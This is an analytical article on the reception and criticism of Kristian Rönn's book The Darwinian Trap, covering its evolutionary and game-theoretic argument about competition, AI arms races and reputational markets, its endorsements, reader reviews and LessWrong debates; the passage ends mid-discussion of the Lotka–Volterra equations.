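# Reception and criticism of Kristian Rönn's The Darwinian Trap

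## The book and its argument

*The Darwinian Trap* is a popular book by the Swedish entrepreneur Kristian Rönn about why people, companies and states keep doing things that leave everybody worse off. Rönn blames competition more than character. He argues that wherever rivals compete to survive, something like natural selection is at work, and it often favours behaviour that helps a competitor now but does damage later. His remedy is to change what competition rewards. Crown Currency, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published the book on 24 September 2024 with the subtitle *The Hidden Evolutionary Forces That Explain Our World (and Threaten Our Future)*. It has 304 pages, according to Penguin Random House's page for *The Darwinian Trap* (2024).

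Rönn came to the subject through philosophy and then business. Normative's *Author Bio* says he earned a philosophy degree from Lund University in 2013 and was a research contributor in 2013–2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that worked on global catastrophic risks. In 2014 he read "Meditations on Moloch", an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander uses the name of a Canaanite god for the hidden incentives that turn people against their common good. Later that year he co-founded Normative, which makes carbon accounting software for companies. He tells this story in the book's prologue, which his Swedish publisher, Fri Tanke, offers as a sample. He also says there that he is an entrepreneur and not an academic, and that scholars had discussed related ideas for years. One of these is the multipolar trap, in which competitors each act sensibly for themselves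 and all end up worse off. He has since stepped down as Normative's chief executive but remains on its board. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as chief executive of Lucid Computing and includes AI governance among his subjects.

Mohrbooks Literary Agency's listing for *The Darwinian Trap* (2024) names buyers for five sets of translation rights: Fri Tanke for Swedish, Nikkei Business for Japanese, Eastone Group for Slovak, Commonwealth Publishing for traditional Chinese and China Science and Technology for simplified Chinese. The Swedish translation has been published as *Darwins demoner* ("Darwin's demons"), but it is unclear whether the other four have been published. Goodreads' page for *The Darwinian Trap* (2024) lists only the English hardcover, e-book and audiobook, but it also omits the Swedish edition, so it is weak evidence that the other translations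 haven't appeared.

### Selection outside biology

Around the time of publication, Rönn condensed the book into three posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In the first, *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, he begins by claiming that natural selection operates under three conditions. Members of a population must differ (variation), the differences must affect which of them survive (selection), and the traits that help survival must carry over to later members (retention). Mice meet all three conditions: they vary in colour, birds of prey catch the conspicuous ones, and the survivors' young inherit the better camouflage.

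None of the conditions refers to genes, so Rönn holds that they apply equally to companies, countries and ideas. Social media platforms, for example, differ in their features. When one introduces infinite scroll or an algorithm that promotes outrage, users spend more time there, and its rivals must adopt the same features or lose their audience, so the features soon spread through the whole industry. Fri Tanke's edition describes a similar case, in which media companies funded by advertising outgrow those that charge a subscription, then set up subsidiaries on the same model. Rönn credits the biologist Richard Dawkins with naming this wider theory "universal Darwinism" in a 1983 article.

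Rönn himself raises the obvious objection that people choose a company's course, whereas mice don't choose their fur. He replies that the difference between natural and "unnatural" selection hardly matters, since a hawk picking out a mouse and a reader picking out a news source are both selecting. His reply covers how traits are selected, but leaves open how much it matters that a company, unlike a mouse, can change its own traits on purpose and copy a competitor's within weeks.

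### Demons and angels

A selection pressure is a feature of an environment that makes some traits or behaviours more likely to survive and spread than others. The hawks, for example, are a selection pressure on the mice. Rönn's central term, the Darwinian demon, means a selection pressure that rewards short-sighted behaviour whose overall results are harmful. It does not refer to the person who gives in to that pressure. He chose the word "Darwinian" to stress where he thinks such pressures come from.

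Rönn introduces the idea with the mining town of Picher, Oklahoma. In the 1920s the district around Picher produced more zinc and lead than anywhere else in the world, and wages were high. Mills crushed the ore, and the operators dumped the waste at the edge of town in heaps that reached 60 metres. The wind blew the dust into people's lungs. By the 1960s the mines had run out, but the heaps remained. A study in the 1990s found raised blood lead levels in 38.3 per cent of Picher's children, compared with two per cent in the rest of the state. Around 2000, state and federal authorities offered the remaining residents money to leave, and Picher is now a ghost town.

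Rönn doubts that the mine bosses were villains. They wanted to get ore out of the ground quickly while the market was booming. The demon of Picher, in his terms, was the economic pressure that lets profitable companies survive and drives unprofitable ones out of business. He thinks people should still answer for selfish choices they make under pressure, but he objects to explanations that blame "bad apples" and ignore the pressure itself.

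Economists already use the term "perverse incentive" for a reward that makes a problem worse. The prologue gives an example from Hanoi in 1902, when the French colonial authorities paid residents for rats' tails. The catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so that they would breed. Rönn says that a demon differs from a perverse incentive because nobody need have designed it. But some of his demons do have designers. In *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, an interview on the businessman Jim Rutt's podcast, The Jim Rutt Show, he discussed the bank Wells Fargo, where managers set sales targets that drove employees to open accounts customers had not asked for. The category therefore includes most perverse incentives but is wider. His first LessWrong post lists cancer, algal blooms, corporate fraud, tax havens, gerrymandering, police ticket quotas and online beauty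 filters together.

Rönn argues that pursuing a narrow aim does harm, rather than merely failing to do good, because resources are scarce. He imagines a company that sells an excellent new sponge and measures its success by profit. The company has nothing against its workers or the local river, but whatever it spends on them it cannot spend on sponges. He concludes that optimising for one thing while staying indifferent to another means working against the other "by default". He grants that self-interest in free markets has also lifted billions of people out of poverty, which suggests that the default has many exceptions. For example, a sponge maker that wastes less material helps both its profits and the river. Rönn's inference is sound where two goals compete for the same resources, but he needs to show case by case that they do.

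In the second post, *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Rönn adds the Darwinian angel, a selection pressure that rewards mutually beneficial cooperation. It explains how bodies and societies can exist even though selection also favours selfishness. A single cell gains by dividing as fast as it can, but unrestrained division is cancer, and an organism whose cells all behaved that way would die. Because selection acts on organisms as well as on cells, it has favoured bodies that police their own cells, which makes cooperation advantageous to the cells.

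Rönn finds the same contest at each major step in the history of life. Short strands of RNA, an early carrier of genetic information, copy themselves faster than long ones and could have crowded out the strands long enough to encode anything useful. Membranes probably protected the long strands. He lists eight such stages in a table, pairing each selfish adaptation with the cooperative answer to it. The last row, for present-day nations and cultures, gives the global arms race as the selfish adaptation and has a question mark in place of the cooperative answer.

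### The overfishing game

Rönn uses game theory to explain why people who can see the damage coming do not stop. He draws on the tragedy of the commons, in which users of a shared resource ruin it although none of them wants that. His example is the cod fishery of the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, which collapsed from overfishing. Each fisher can keep to a quota or exceed it, and so can the others. Rönn describes the four outcomes in words. The numbers here are added for illustration and represent the single fisher's payoff, where higher is better.

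| | Others keep to the quota | Others overfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fisher keeps to the quota** | Fish stocks last for everyone (3) | The fisher loses out; the others gain for a while (0) |
| **Fisher overfishes** | The fisher gains for a while; the others lose out (4) | Stocks collapse quickly and everyone loses (1) |

If the others keep to the quota, the fisher gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by overfishing. If the others overfish, the fisher gets 0 by keeping to the quota, which only leaves more fish for them, and 1 by overfishing. Overfishing is the better choice in both columns of the table, so the fisher does not need to guess what the others will do. Everyone else faces the same payoffs, so they all overfish and get 1 each, when they could each have had 3. Game theorists call this an inefficient Nash equilibrium, because no player can do better by changing course alone, though all would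 do better if they changed together.

The argument depends on the order of the payoffs. The outcome worth 4 has to be better for the fisher than the one worth 3, which it will be if one boat's extra catch barely reduces the stock, or if the fisher cares much more about this season than about later ones. A fisher who owned the whole bank would have no reason to cheat. Neither would one who faced a fine of 2 for exceeding the quota, since cheating would then bring 2 in the first column and −1 in the second, while keeping to the quota would bring 3 and 0. Rönn agrees that laws or economic incentives can change the game in this way. In the interview with Rutt, he said he thinks the Baltic Sea has a chance of recovery because the European Union now polices fishing and pollution there.

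Selection operates when the game goes on for a long time. Without enforcement, cheaters do better than cooperators, more players start cheating, and eventually no cooperators remain. Rönn therefore thinks good intentions are not enough. In his third post, he says that anyone who refuses to play loses to those who keep playing, and the harm happens anyway.

### Three arms races

The middle part of the book applies this reasoning to three contests, with a chapter for each. The first is over resources. Felling a tree took days with a stone axe and takes seconds with a modern harvester. In Rönn's account, the societies that exploited nature most ruthlessly grew strong enough to displace those that lived within its limits. He connects this with the threat of extinction he says now faces nearly half of all species.

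The second contest is over power. Controlling resources requires weapons, and a state whose rivals are arming cannot safely remain unarmed. The scientists at Los Alamos built the atomic bomb in the belief that Germany was trying to build one first. Once such weapons exist, even a small yearly risk of their use accumulates over time. Rutt calculated on the podcast that an event with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year has about an 87 per cent chance of happening within a century (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Rönn mentioned that his friend Seth Baum, who has modelled the risk of nuclear war, estimates it at about 1 per cent a year, which gives 63 per cent by the same formula. Both calculations assume that the yearly risk stays constant. The idea that competition pushes towards ever deadlier inventions also underlies Rönn's Fragility of Life Hypothesis, the suggestion that natural selection tends to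 produce the means of life's own destruction and that Earth's survival so far may be luck.

The third contest is over intelligence, with the United States and China as the main rivals. Rönn treats AI as a special case because it is a technology for making other technologies. Human intelligence has so far limited how lethal weapons can be, and AI might remove that limit. A state could then want to be the first to have a weapon capable of ending all life, as the ultimate deterrent. Rönn adds that this could happen well before any AI system was able to seize control.

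### Why aligned AI might find no buyers

Rönn then turns to technical alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act reliably in line with human values. Even if researchers solve it, somebody still has to choose the well-behaved system over one that serves its owner better, and Rönn expects many not to. Company heads want profit, and military leaders want more lethal weapons. Some countries might drop their safety rules to attract AI firms, much as tax havens drop their taxes. He therefore thinks technical alignment is necessary but not enough without "societal" alignment, meaning governance that makes it advantageous, as well as right, to use systems that serve everyone.

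His evidence is a survey on self-driving cars published in *Science* in 2016. As he reports it, most people thought cars should protect everyone, including pedestrians, even at the expense of the people inside, yet they were three times less likely to buy such a car. The original research, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), broadly supports his account. It consisted of six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But approval depended heavily on the number of pedestrians saved. In the second survey, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

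"Three times" is rounded up from 2.6, the ratio between two median ratings in the third survey. The 259 participants imagined themselves in the car with somebody else, in particular a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy it on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. The ratio therefore compares ratings, not numbers of buyers. Another pair of medians, 59 and 21, gives a ratio closer to three, but it compares unregulated cars with cars that the government requires to minimise casualties.

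The survey's questions about regulation matter more for Rönn's case than the rounding does. He moves directly from the survey to calling for stronger governance, but Bonnefon and colleagues had also asked participants about regulation. Average support for a legal duty to sacrifice the passenger stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The researchers warned that such a law could put buyers off, delay the spread of safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented, though they added that opinions on such a new issue might change. Their results support Rönn's account of the problem but make his solution look harder to achieve. The participants were also private buyers imagining a rare kind of crash, a situation quite unlike that of the generals and chief executives he has in mind.

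Rönn sees two ways out of the trap. One is a central authority strong enough to punish those who break the rules, but he fears a global one could become totalitarian. He prefers the other, which is decentralised pressure through reputation. People would bet on the good and harm each organisation will do in a "reputational market", and suppliers and investors would shun organisations with a poor score.

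## Endorsements, press coverage and readers' reviews

Six well-known people endorsed *The Darwinian Trap*, and most of the coverage since then has been interviews with Rönn. There is little independent criticism, and most of it comes from members of Goodreads, a book review website. Most readers who discuss Rönn's remedies have doubts about them, even when they like his account of the problem.

### Six endorsements

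Penguin Random House most prominently features Eric Ries, author of the business book *The Lean Startup*, who calls Rönn's book "essential reading" and a hopeful look at how rewarding the wrong things has caused some of the world's most stubborn problems. The bookseller Allstora prints the other five endorsements. Chris Anderson, the head of the conference organisation TED, thinks the book could "break the spiral of self-interest". The physicist Max Tegmark, who also writes about AI, recommends it as an account of how and why people must collaborate. William MacAskill, a philosopher who argues for giving much more weight to future generations, likes its alternative to blaming bad actors. Liv Boeree, who hosts the podcast *Win-Win*, writes that Rönn unmasks humanity's true enemy and "shows us the path to victory". Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford University, finds the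 case against narrow objectives compelling. He calls the book "unmissable" and is the only one of the six to allow that readers may disagree with it.

Most of this praise is for Rönn's diagnosis. Boeree praises his proposed solution the most. None of the six endorsers mentions reputational markets, though they wrote only a few sentences each. None is an evolutionary biologist or a specialist in prediction markets, so their support is little evidence that Rönn has the biology right or that his market would work.

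Publishers collect endorsements like these before a book comes out, choosing whom to ask and printing only what will help sales. Blue Cypress Books, a bookshop, quoted MacAskill while it still listed the book as "Not Yet Published". Six people with reputations to protect were willing to recommend the book, but readers can't tell from the endorsements how many others declined or what reservations the six kept to themselves. Shops can also make endorsements look more independent than they are. Allstora prints its five under the heading "Critical Reviews", and Audible, which sells the audiobook, uses "Critic reviews".

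The quotations were also edited. Mohrbooks, the agency that handles translation rights, has a longer version of MacAskill's endorsement, in which he begins by calling himself "a giant fan" of Rönn's journey through philosophy and entrepreneurship. The publisher's version omits that line, which would have shown readers that MacAskill admired the author as well as the book.

Boeree has a closer connection to Rönn. He called her a friend in his interview with Jim Rutt, who had found her name in the book's acknowledgements. MacAskill and Frey have both worked at Oxford, as Rönn once did, but sharing a large university is weak evidence of a personal tie. Boeree's endorsement may be honest, but it deserves the least weight as independent evidence because it is the most enthusiastic of the six and her friendship with Rönn is the best documented.

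### Interviews instead of reviews

Searches found no review of the book in the American trade magazines *Kirkus Reviews* and *Publishers Weekly*, in newspapers or in the Swedish press. They could easily have missed one, particularly in a library journal or in Slovakia, where a publisher bought the translation rights. But publishers normally quote favourable press reviews, and Penguin Random House's page for the book quotes only Ries.

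The Darwinian Trap featured in many podcasts and talks. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, released an interview before publication and urged listeners to preorder the book. Interviews followed on The Superhumanize Podcast in November 2024, The Jim Rutt Show in December and The Kathryn Zox Show in March 2025. London Futurists, a discussion group, held a webinar on 15 February 2025 at which Rönn took audience questions. He also spoke at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which MacAskill helped to found. Many of these hosts and audiences were already interested in existential risk.

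Several podcast and event hosts invited Rönn to discuss the book, which shows their interest but not their opinion of it. The Foresight Institute, London Futurists and The Kathryn Zox Show all introduced him with sentences from the publisher's description of the book. Keen On America, a podcast hosted by the technology writer Andrew Keen, had its own summary, which is a little more sceptical. It describes Rönn's proposal to control the supply of AI chips, much as treaties restrict nuclear materials, and mentions the "obvious challenges" of United Nations-style regulation.

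Two hosts tested Rönn's ideas. Rutt concentrated on the market proposal, while Spencer Greenberg questioned the central concept in Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025). Rönn had defined a Darwinian demon as a selection pressure to behave in ways that harm others, and his first example was a predator. Greenberg pointed out that harming others is not the same as being short-sighted. Wolves harm deer, for instance, but a pack that never eats too many of them can live well for a very long time.

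Rönn agreed and turned to cases where the two go together. A mutation might make a predator so fast that it eats all its prey and then starves, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Natural selection cannot prevent this, he said, because it favours whatever works in the next generation, regardless of later effects. He had first noticed the problem about 15 years earlier, when the predators in simple simulations he wrote kept wiping out everything, including themselves.

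Greenberg suggested that selection might work against short-sightedness, since groups that destroy themselves disappear and more prudent groups remain. Rönn accepted that selection can favour cooperative groups, but he worried about a change that kills everything on the planet, because no prudent group would be left to take over.

This is a good answer about extinction, but it leaves the definition unsettled. The prologue to the Swedish edition (Fri Tanke, 2025) makes short-sightedness part of the definition, which then covers the predator that eats all its prey but not the ordinary wolf. The definition Rönn gave Greenberg covers both, and it would also cover almost any contest with a loser, including a good bakery taking customers from a bad one.

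### The Goodreads ratings

On 20 December 2025, the book had a mean rating of 3.73 out of five on Goodreads, from 75 ratings. There were 23 five-star ratings, 25 four-star, 13 three-star, 12 two-star and two one-star. Another 3,475 members had marked the book as one they wanted to read, which suggests that many more people had heard of it than had finished it.

These numbers can't support fine distinctions. If the 75 raters were a random sample of the book's readers, the margin of error on the mean would be about a quarter of a star in either direction. But people choose whether to rate a book, and an author's friends may be more eager to do so than strangers. Ten more five-star ratings would have raised the mean to 3.88. The averages for separate editions are even less reliable. In November 2025, Goodreads' list of editions showed the hardcover at 3.86 from 58 ratings and the Kindle edition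 at 3.29 from seven. One more five-star rating would have raised the Kindle average to 3.5.

Goodreads also had 17 reviews, written by at most 16 people. Accounts named Kindra and Kindra McRobbie posted almost the same text, in February and October 2025 respectively. If both accounts also gave star ratings, the 75 ratings include that reader twice.

Three of the warmest reviews come from accounts that have reviewed nothing else. One, dated the day after publication, calls Rönn's model of decentralised governance "exactly what the world needs right now". Another compares reading the book to putting on new glasses, and the third calls its approach thoughtful and practical. Nothing links these accounts to Rönn or his publisher, and some people join a website because one book impressed them. But these are also the reviewers who praise his remedies without reservation, so most of the evidence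 that those remedies persuaded ordinary readers comes from accounts with no other reviews.

### Praise for the diagnosis, doubt about the cure

The more experienced reviewers are harder to convince. Hampus Jakobsson writes that he loves many things about the book, and he adds the example of food, which he says keeps getting tastier and less healthy because price, convenience and appetite all push it that way, while fewer people understand what they are eating because fewer cook. But he doesn't believe in Rönn's solution, which he describes as a "stock exchange of alignment", though he admits he has nothing better to suggest.

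David Wood's review is also favourable. He credits Rönn with explaining clearly how selection can act on genes, individuals and groups at once. He thinks the proposed solutions are probably insufficient "in the form presented", though useful for starting a discussion. He suggests that a mixture of central control and reputation markets might work best. Wood chairs London Futurists and posted the review the day before the group's webinar with Rönn. His reservations are more telling because, as a host, he had reason to be kind.

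Mary Argetsvell found the book engaging and accessible, with many strong examples, although some of its analogies worked better than others. Her only complaint was that some solutions were excellent in theory but seemed completely unachievable in practice. Martin Polakovič, writing in Slovak, was much harsher. He thought Rönn assessed existential risks well, but he called the part about solving them idealistic to the point of being infantile and badly out of touch with reality. He gave the book a two and told readers they could safely skip it.

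Martin Smedjeback is a partial exception. He finds that most of the many books he has read about the gravest dangers facing humanity offer no effective remedy, whereas Rönn at least proposes one. He likes the idea of a reputation system that rewards companies for safety and cooperation, and notes that Rönn thinks it would need support from regulation. He has doubts about the other part of the plan, a powerful international authority. Countries in the European Union have given up some power because they all benefit, but he is unsure that the whole world could do the same in time, especially in the current political climate.

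The others mostly think Rönn asks for too much, but Kindra felt he asked for too little. After so many pages about threats to human survival, the closing advice seemed to be to vote and shop with care, which Kindra called "an enormous let down". The disappointment is understandable, but the review isn't a fair test of the whole remedy, because Kindra found the book depressing, stopped about three-quarters of the way through and skipped to the last chapter. Judging by the page numbers in Fri Tanke's table of contents, Kindra stopped in the chapter on centralised power, just before the one on decentralised governance and reputation, and so may have missed most of the case for reputational markets.

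These reviews are limited evidence about the remedy because they are short and no reviewer explains how a reputational market would fail, such as whether traders would manipulate it or companies would ignore their scores. The reviewers also judged the remedy against problems as large as climate change and nuclear war, and almost any proposal looks weak by that standard. Even so, people who otherwise disagree about the book had similar doubts about the remedy. Not all of them accept the diagnosis, either; Andrea Wenger, who read an advance copy, suspects that capitalism and colonialism explain short-term thinking better than evolution does.

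### Is the book an advertisement?

In a one-sentence review on 31 December 2024, a reader called Paul wrote that the book was probably part of "a marketing campaign for the author's good boy certification software". He gave no evidence, but it is reasonable to ask whether the book is marketing, because Rönn co-founded a carbon accounting company and then wrote a book in favour of measuring the good and harm that organisations do.

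Rönn is open about the connection between the book and his company, Normative. Penguin Random House's author note mentions the company in its first sentence. In the prologue, Rönn says the book's ideas inspired him to start it and that he wanted an accounting system that better reflected what people value. Normative began with greenhouse gases, and he says that working there strengthened his belief that people can bring their actions into line with their values. He also told Greenberg that he had never thought climate change was the most important cause. He chose it because global governance had the most momentum in that field, and he wanted to learn how such governance could work.

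Paul also describes Normative's software inaccurately. It calculates emissions and does not certify anyone as virtuous. A reputational market, in which people bet on future conduct, would be a different product.

Although Rönn has disclosed his interest, he still has one. He told Greenberg that he wanted standards for calculating companies' emissions to become a legal requirement in many countries. He also said that, on average, about 90 per cent of a company's emissions come from its supply chain, so companies with climate targets must put pressure on their suppliers. Such legal requirements and pressure on suppliers would both create more customers for carbon accounting software. His newer company, Lucid Computing, raises the same issue because it develops technology to monitor where export-controlled AI chips are, and Rönn has argued for controlling the supply of such chips.

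The overlap between the book and Rönn's business does not show whether he is sincere or mainly promoting his company, since an entrepreneur who believes a problem is urgent may well start a company to work on it. The stronger reason for caution is that he cites his experience at Normative to support his optimism. He is judging his own company, so readers would need independent evidence that its measurements have changed how businesses behave.

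## The LessWrong discussion: does evolution explain social problems?

The most detailed criticism of Rönn's evolutionary argument comes from LessWrong, where he posted his three-part summary of the book. Only a handful of people took part, but they knew the subject and discussed the theory in more depth than the book's reviewers did. The first post drew about 15 comments, roughly a third by Rönn himself. The second drew six and the third apparently none. At last count the second post (4 September 2024) had 50 points and the third (11 October 2024) had 13, where points are votes for minus votes against and established members' votes count for more. Apart from Rönn's sequels, the only later piece listed as linking to the first post is "Cancer; A Crime Story" (November 2025), which compares a tumour cell with bank staff who open fake accounts. It had 19 points on LessWrong and 8 on the Effective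 Altruism Forum.

### Old ideas and a newer remedy

A commenter called Seb thought many of the book's concepts were already well known on LessWrong and among effective altruists. Seb suggested that the book's contribution was to make multipolar traps the central idea, to present them as the root of existential risks, and to propose escaping them through value chains, the networks of suppliers and investors that every company depends on. Seb wrote that the last of these might be the most novel. Rönn replied that this was correct.

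Commenting on the second post, Seb repeated the point about familiarity, praised the concrete examples, and found the closing appeal to rationality, empathy and foresight vague. Rönn promised a better transition to the solutions. Another commenter, Maxime, planned to use the post in a project on the values of alien civilisations. Maxime matched Rönn's "demons" to the standard term individual selection, and his "angels" to kin selection (selection acting on relatives) and multilevel selection (which includes selection acting on groups).

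Rönn says at the start of each post that he wants to popularise multipolar traps, and familiar ideas are no great fault in a popular book. But reputational markets, the part that he and Seb both considered newest, got the least attention. Later instalments of a series often lose readers, so the post's score of 13 is weak evidence about the proposal's merit. Still, the proposal went largely untested on a forum where many people are interested in prediction markets.

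### Is natural selection an optimisation algorithm?

In the first post, Rönn calls evolution a "universal optimization algorithm", meaning a procedure that searches for whatever scores best on some measure. A commenter called Dan objected that this is a common misconception and cited *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) by the philosopher Samir Okasha. The book examines what Okasha calls "agential thinking". Wilson, in a review also titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, explains this as treating evolved things as agents that pursue goals through strategies. Veit (2021) points out in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that popular culture often treats evolution itself as an agent, with "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst.

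Another commenter replied that Okasha's book never uses the word "algorithm" and repeatedly accepts that selection is an optimising process, though it also discusses how far selection falls short of the best result. Rönn said he was happy to use "process" instead, since the two words meant much the same to him, and asked how "algorithm" might mislead people. The commenter had been defending Rönn against Dan and had no objection to either word, so Rönn's question went unanswered.

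Rönn's overfishing example suggests an answer. If fishers meet in random pairs and a share *x* of them keep to the quota, then under the payoffs given earlier a quota-keeper earns 3*x* on average and an overfisher earns 4*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 3*x*. Overfishers always earn 1 more, so overfishing spreads. But the average across all fishers is 1 + 2*x*, which falls from 3 to 1 as the quota-keepers disappear. Selection favours the more successful strategy at every step, yet everyone ends up poorer. This is what Rönn wants to show, and the word "optimisation" obscures it by suggesting that something is improving overall.

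Part of the thread then turned to whether natural selection itself exists, or only the patterns of physical objects that we use the term to describe. Members had a similar argument under *Evolution is an observation not a process*, where one replied that every word is part of our description of the world, so pointing this out about a few words is uninformative. That reply seems right, and the issue is not specific to Rönn.

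A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, raises the more practical worry that calling evolution an optimiser can do more harm than good. The commenter's example is "Sharp Left Turn", a well-known post on AI risk that used an evolutionary analogy. A long debate about the analogy followed, which the commenter thinks a direct argument would have avoided. Similarly, most of the comments on Rönn's first post were about evolution, and hardly any were about nuclear weapons, AI or climate change.

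### Analogy or mechanism?

One commenter asked whether Rönn was using "evolution" only by analogy. They objected that Rönn ignored the other forces of biological evolution, considered only selection in one direction, and picked examples of short-term harm. Selection, they wrote, also explains why bodies resist cancer, why viruses usually spare their hosts, and why animals cooperate. The commenter added that nobody has a theory of the business cycle based on gene frequencies. Rönn does not appear to have replied.

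His second post deals with the complaint about harm, since it describes how selection produced cells, bodies and societies. He later suggested on The Jim Rutt Show that the most successful religions may owe some of their success to recruiting members and penalising those who leave. Selection among cultures can therefore favour groups whose members cooperate closely but are miserable, which he called "bad cooperation".

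The complaint about forces other than selection is harder to answer. Biologists usually list three: mutation, migration between populations, and genetic drift, or change due to chance. Drift matters most in small populations, where luck can outweigh a real advantage. There are only a few large social media companies, so a feature might be common because the company that invented it happened to succeed for other reasons. A practice being common therefore doesn't prove that competition rewarded it.

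Rönn's argument also depends on the direction of selection, which can push a trait steadily one way or act against both extremes, as it does with human birth weight. A website with no advertising may go bankrupt, and one with too much may lose its visitors. In that case, competition keeps advertising near a middle level rather than causing a race to the bottom. Rönn needs to show that a given pressure has no such limit, or that the limit comes too late.

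A year later, on Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg asked Rönn whether evolution applies literally. Rönn said it does, with memes, Dawkins's term for units of culture, being what gets copied. In business, a meme often takes the form of a strategy document. One company makes money by charging advertisers per click, and others copy the model. Countries also copy laws, such as those that recognise corporations as legal persons. Greenberg added that employees take practices with them when they join or start another company.

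Economists have argued about this for decades. Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen defend what they call generalised Darwinism, the view that variation, selection and inheritance operate in societies, though the details differ from biology. On this view, a manager's deliberate choice is one way that variation and selection happen. Edith Penrose, by contrast, argued in 1952 that biological analogies distracted economists from the fact that people in firms, unlike genes, make decisions for reasons.

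The same dispute also arises over AI. The first LessWrong thread includes a link to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper that applies evolutionary reasoning to competition among AI systems. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans*, cdkg recommends a reply that, in cdkg's opinion, finds serious problems with such reasoning. In that reply, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent planners direct it. Dog breeders, for example, can select for docility.

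"Only by analogy" is too harsh, because businesses do vary, compete and copy one another. But Hodgson and Knudsen themselves say that the general principles can't explain any particular case without further facts, which supports the commenter's remark about the business cycle. We can infer very little about which practices will spread from the fact that companies meet the three conditions for selection.

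### Must defectors win?

One commenter disputed Rönn's prediction that defectors (those who cheat) take over when nothing enforces cooperation, citing the paper "FDT in an evolutionary environment". Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Two such agents who recognise each other will cooperate, because each knows the other will reach the same conclusion. The commenter suggested that limited reasoning ability may be an important cause of cheating.

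The fishing payoffs show how this could work. Suppose some fishers keep to the quota only with partners they recognise as similar to themselves, and overfish with everyone else. If they make up a share *p* of the population, they earn 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average. Ordinary overfishers never find a partner to exploit, so they earn only 1. The selective cooperators therefore earn more, even when they are rare.

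Selective cooperators are vulnerable to impostors, though. A cheat earns 4 from each cooperator if undetected and 1 if detected. If almost everyone is a selective cooperator, cheating is the worse strategy only when detection succeeds more than a third of the time. The outcome therefore depends more on how well the players can tell whom to trust than on how clever they are.

Rönn called the objection a good point and replied that survivorship bias was at work. Observers like us need complex life, and complex life needs cooperation, so we were bound to find ourselves somewhere cooperation is common. That may explain why cooperation on Earth is weak evidence about the rest of the universe, but it does not answer the claim that cooperators can outcompete cheats. He could have pointed out that his prediction applied only where nothing enforces cooperation, and that recognising cheats is a form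 of enforcement. The objection also supports his remedy, because reputations are meant to let people recognise whom to trust.

### The Fragility of Life Hypothesis

Survivorship bias is central to the second post. Rönn borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones carry manageable risks, and a black one destroys civilisation. Rönn applies this to mutations. Most are harmless to life as a whole, but a black ball would be a "kamikaze mutation" that spreads because it helps its carriers at first and then ends all life. No such mutation has occurred on Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if one had. His Fragility of Life Hypothesis is that evolution tends towards such mutations.

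He illustrates this with an imaginary universe of 10 billion sealed rooms, each containing an ecosystem. In every generation a kamikaze gene arises with a frequency of one in six and uses up all the resources. Rönn describes this as a sixth of the population carrying the gene, but his figures work only if it means that a sixth of the remaining rooms die. The expected number of rooms left after 126 generations is then

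10¹⁰ × (5/6)¹²⁶ ≈ 1.05.

Anyone alive in the last room would look back on 126 generations without a disaster and might conclude that life is safe. Using Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a risk from past trials, they would put the chance of disaster in the next generation at 1 in 128. The real chance is 1 in 6, about 21 times higher. A long record of survival can therefore be very weak evidence of safety when only survivors can examine the record.

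Rönn's thought experiment does not prove that life is fragile, because he chose the one-in-six risk himself. In a universe where no room ever died, the inhabitants would look back on exactly the same history. His claim that they can infer nothing about the risk from their existence is also disputable. The safe universe has 10 billion inhabited rooms, while the dangerous one has about one. Some philosophers hold that we should expect to find ourselves in a universe with more observers, in which case being alive is strong evidence for safety. Others reject this reasoning because it would let people conclude that the universe is crowded without investigating it.

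Rönn says he doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true, and he offers four kinds of evidence. The best documented is evolutionary suicide in single species. Colonies of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* share resources when food is short, but freeloaders can evolve and drive the colony to extinction. Rönn acknowledges that these cases are not black balls, because the rest of life survives.

His second kind of evidence is the fossil record. He lists six catastrophes that living things may have caused, including the Great Oxidation Event about 2.4 billion years ago, when bacteria released oxygen that poisoned many other organisms. Most of his explanations are tentative, and two begin with volcanic activity. All six events left survivors, so they are evidence of resilience as well as danger.

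The third kind of evidence is that we have found no aliens. Rönn cites an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler that the evolutionary steps to intelligence are so improbable that we may be alone in the observable universe. But a step can be improbable without anything destroying the life that fails to take it. A galaxy full of bacteria would look as silent to us as a galaxy of dead planets. His last kind of evidence, the danger from nuclear war, AI and engineered pandemics, concerns human civilisation much more than life in general. He cites one projection that five billion people would die after a war between Russia and the United States. That would be an immense disaster, but a great deal of life would survive it.

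Seb asked for the best arguments against the hypothesis, and Rönn gave a good one. Once life is diverse enough, a single mutant will struggle to kill all of it, and the survivors' populations should then stabilise. He referred to the competitive Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model species that compete for resources:

d*N*ᵢ/d*t* = *r*ᵢ*N*ᵢ(1 − Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ*N*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ)

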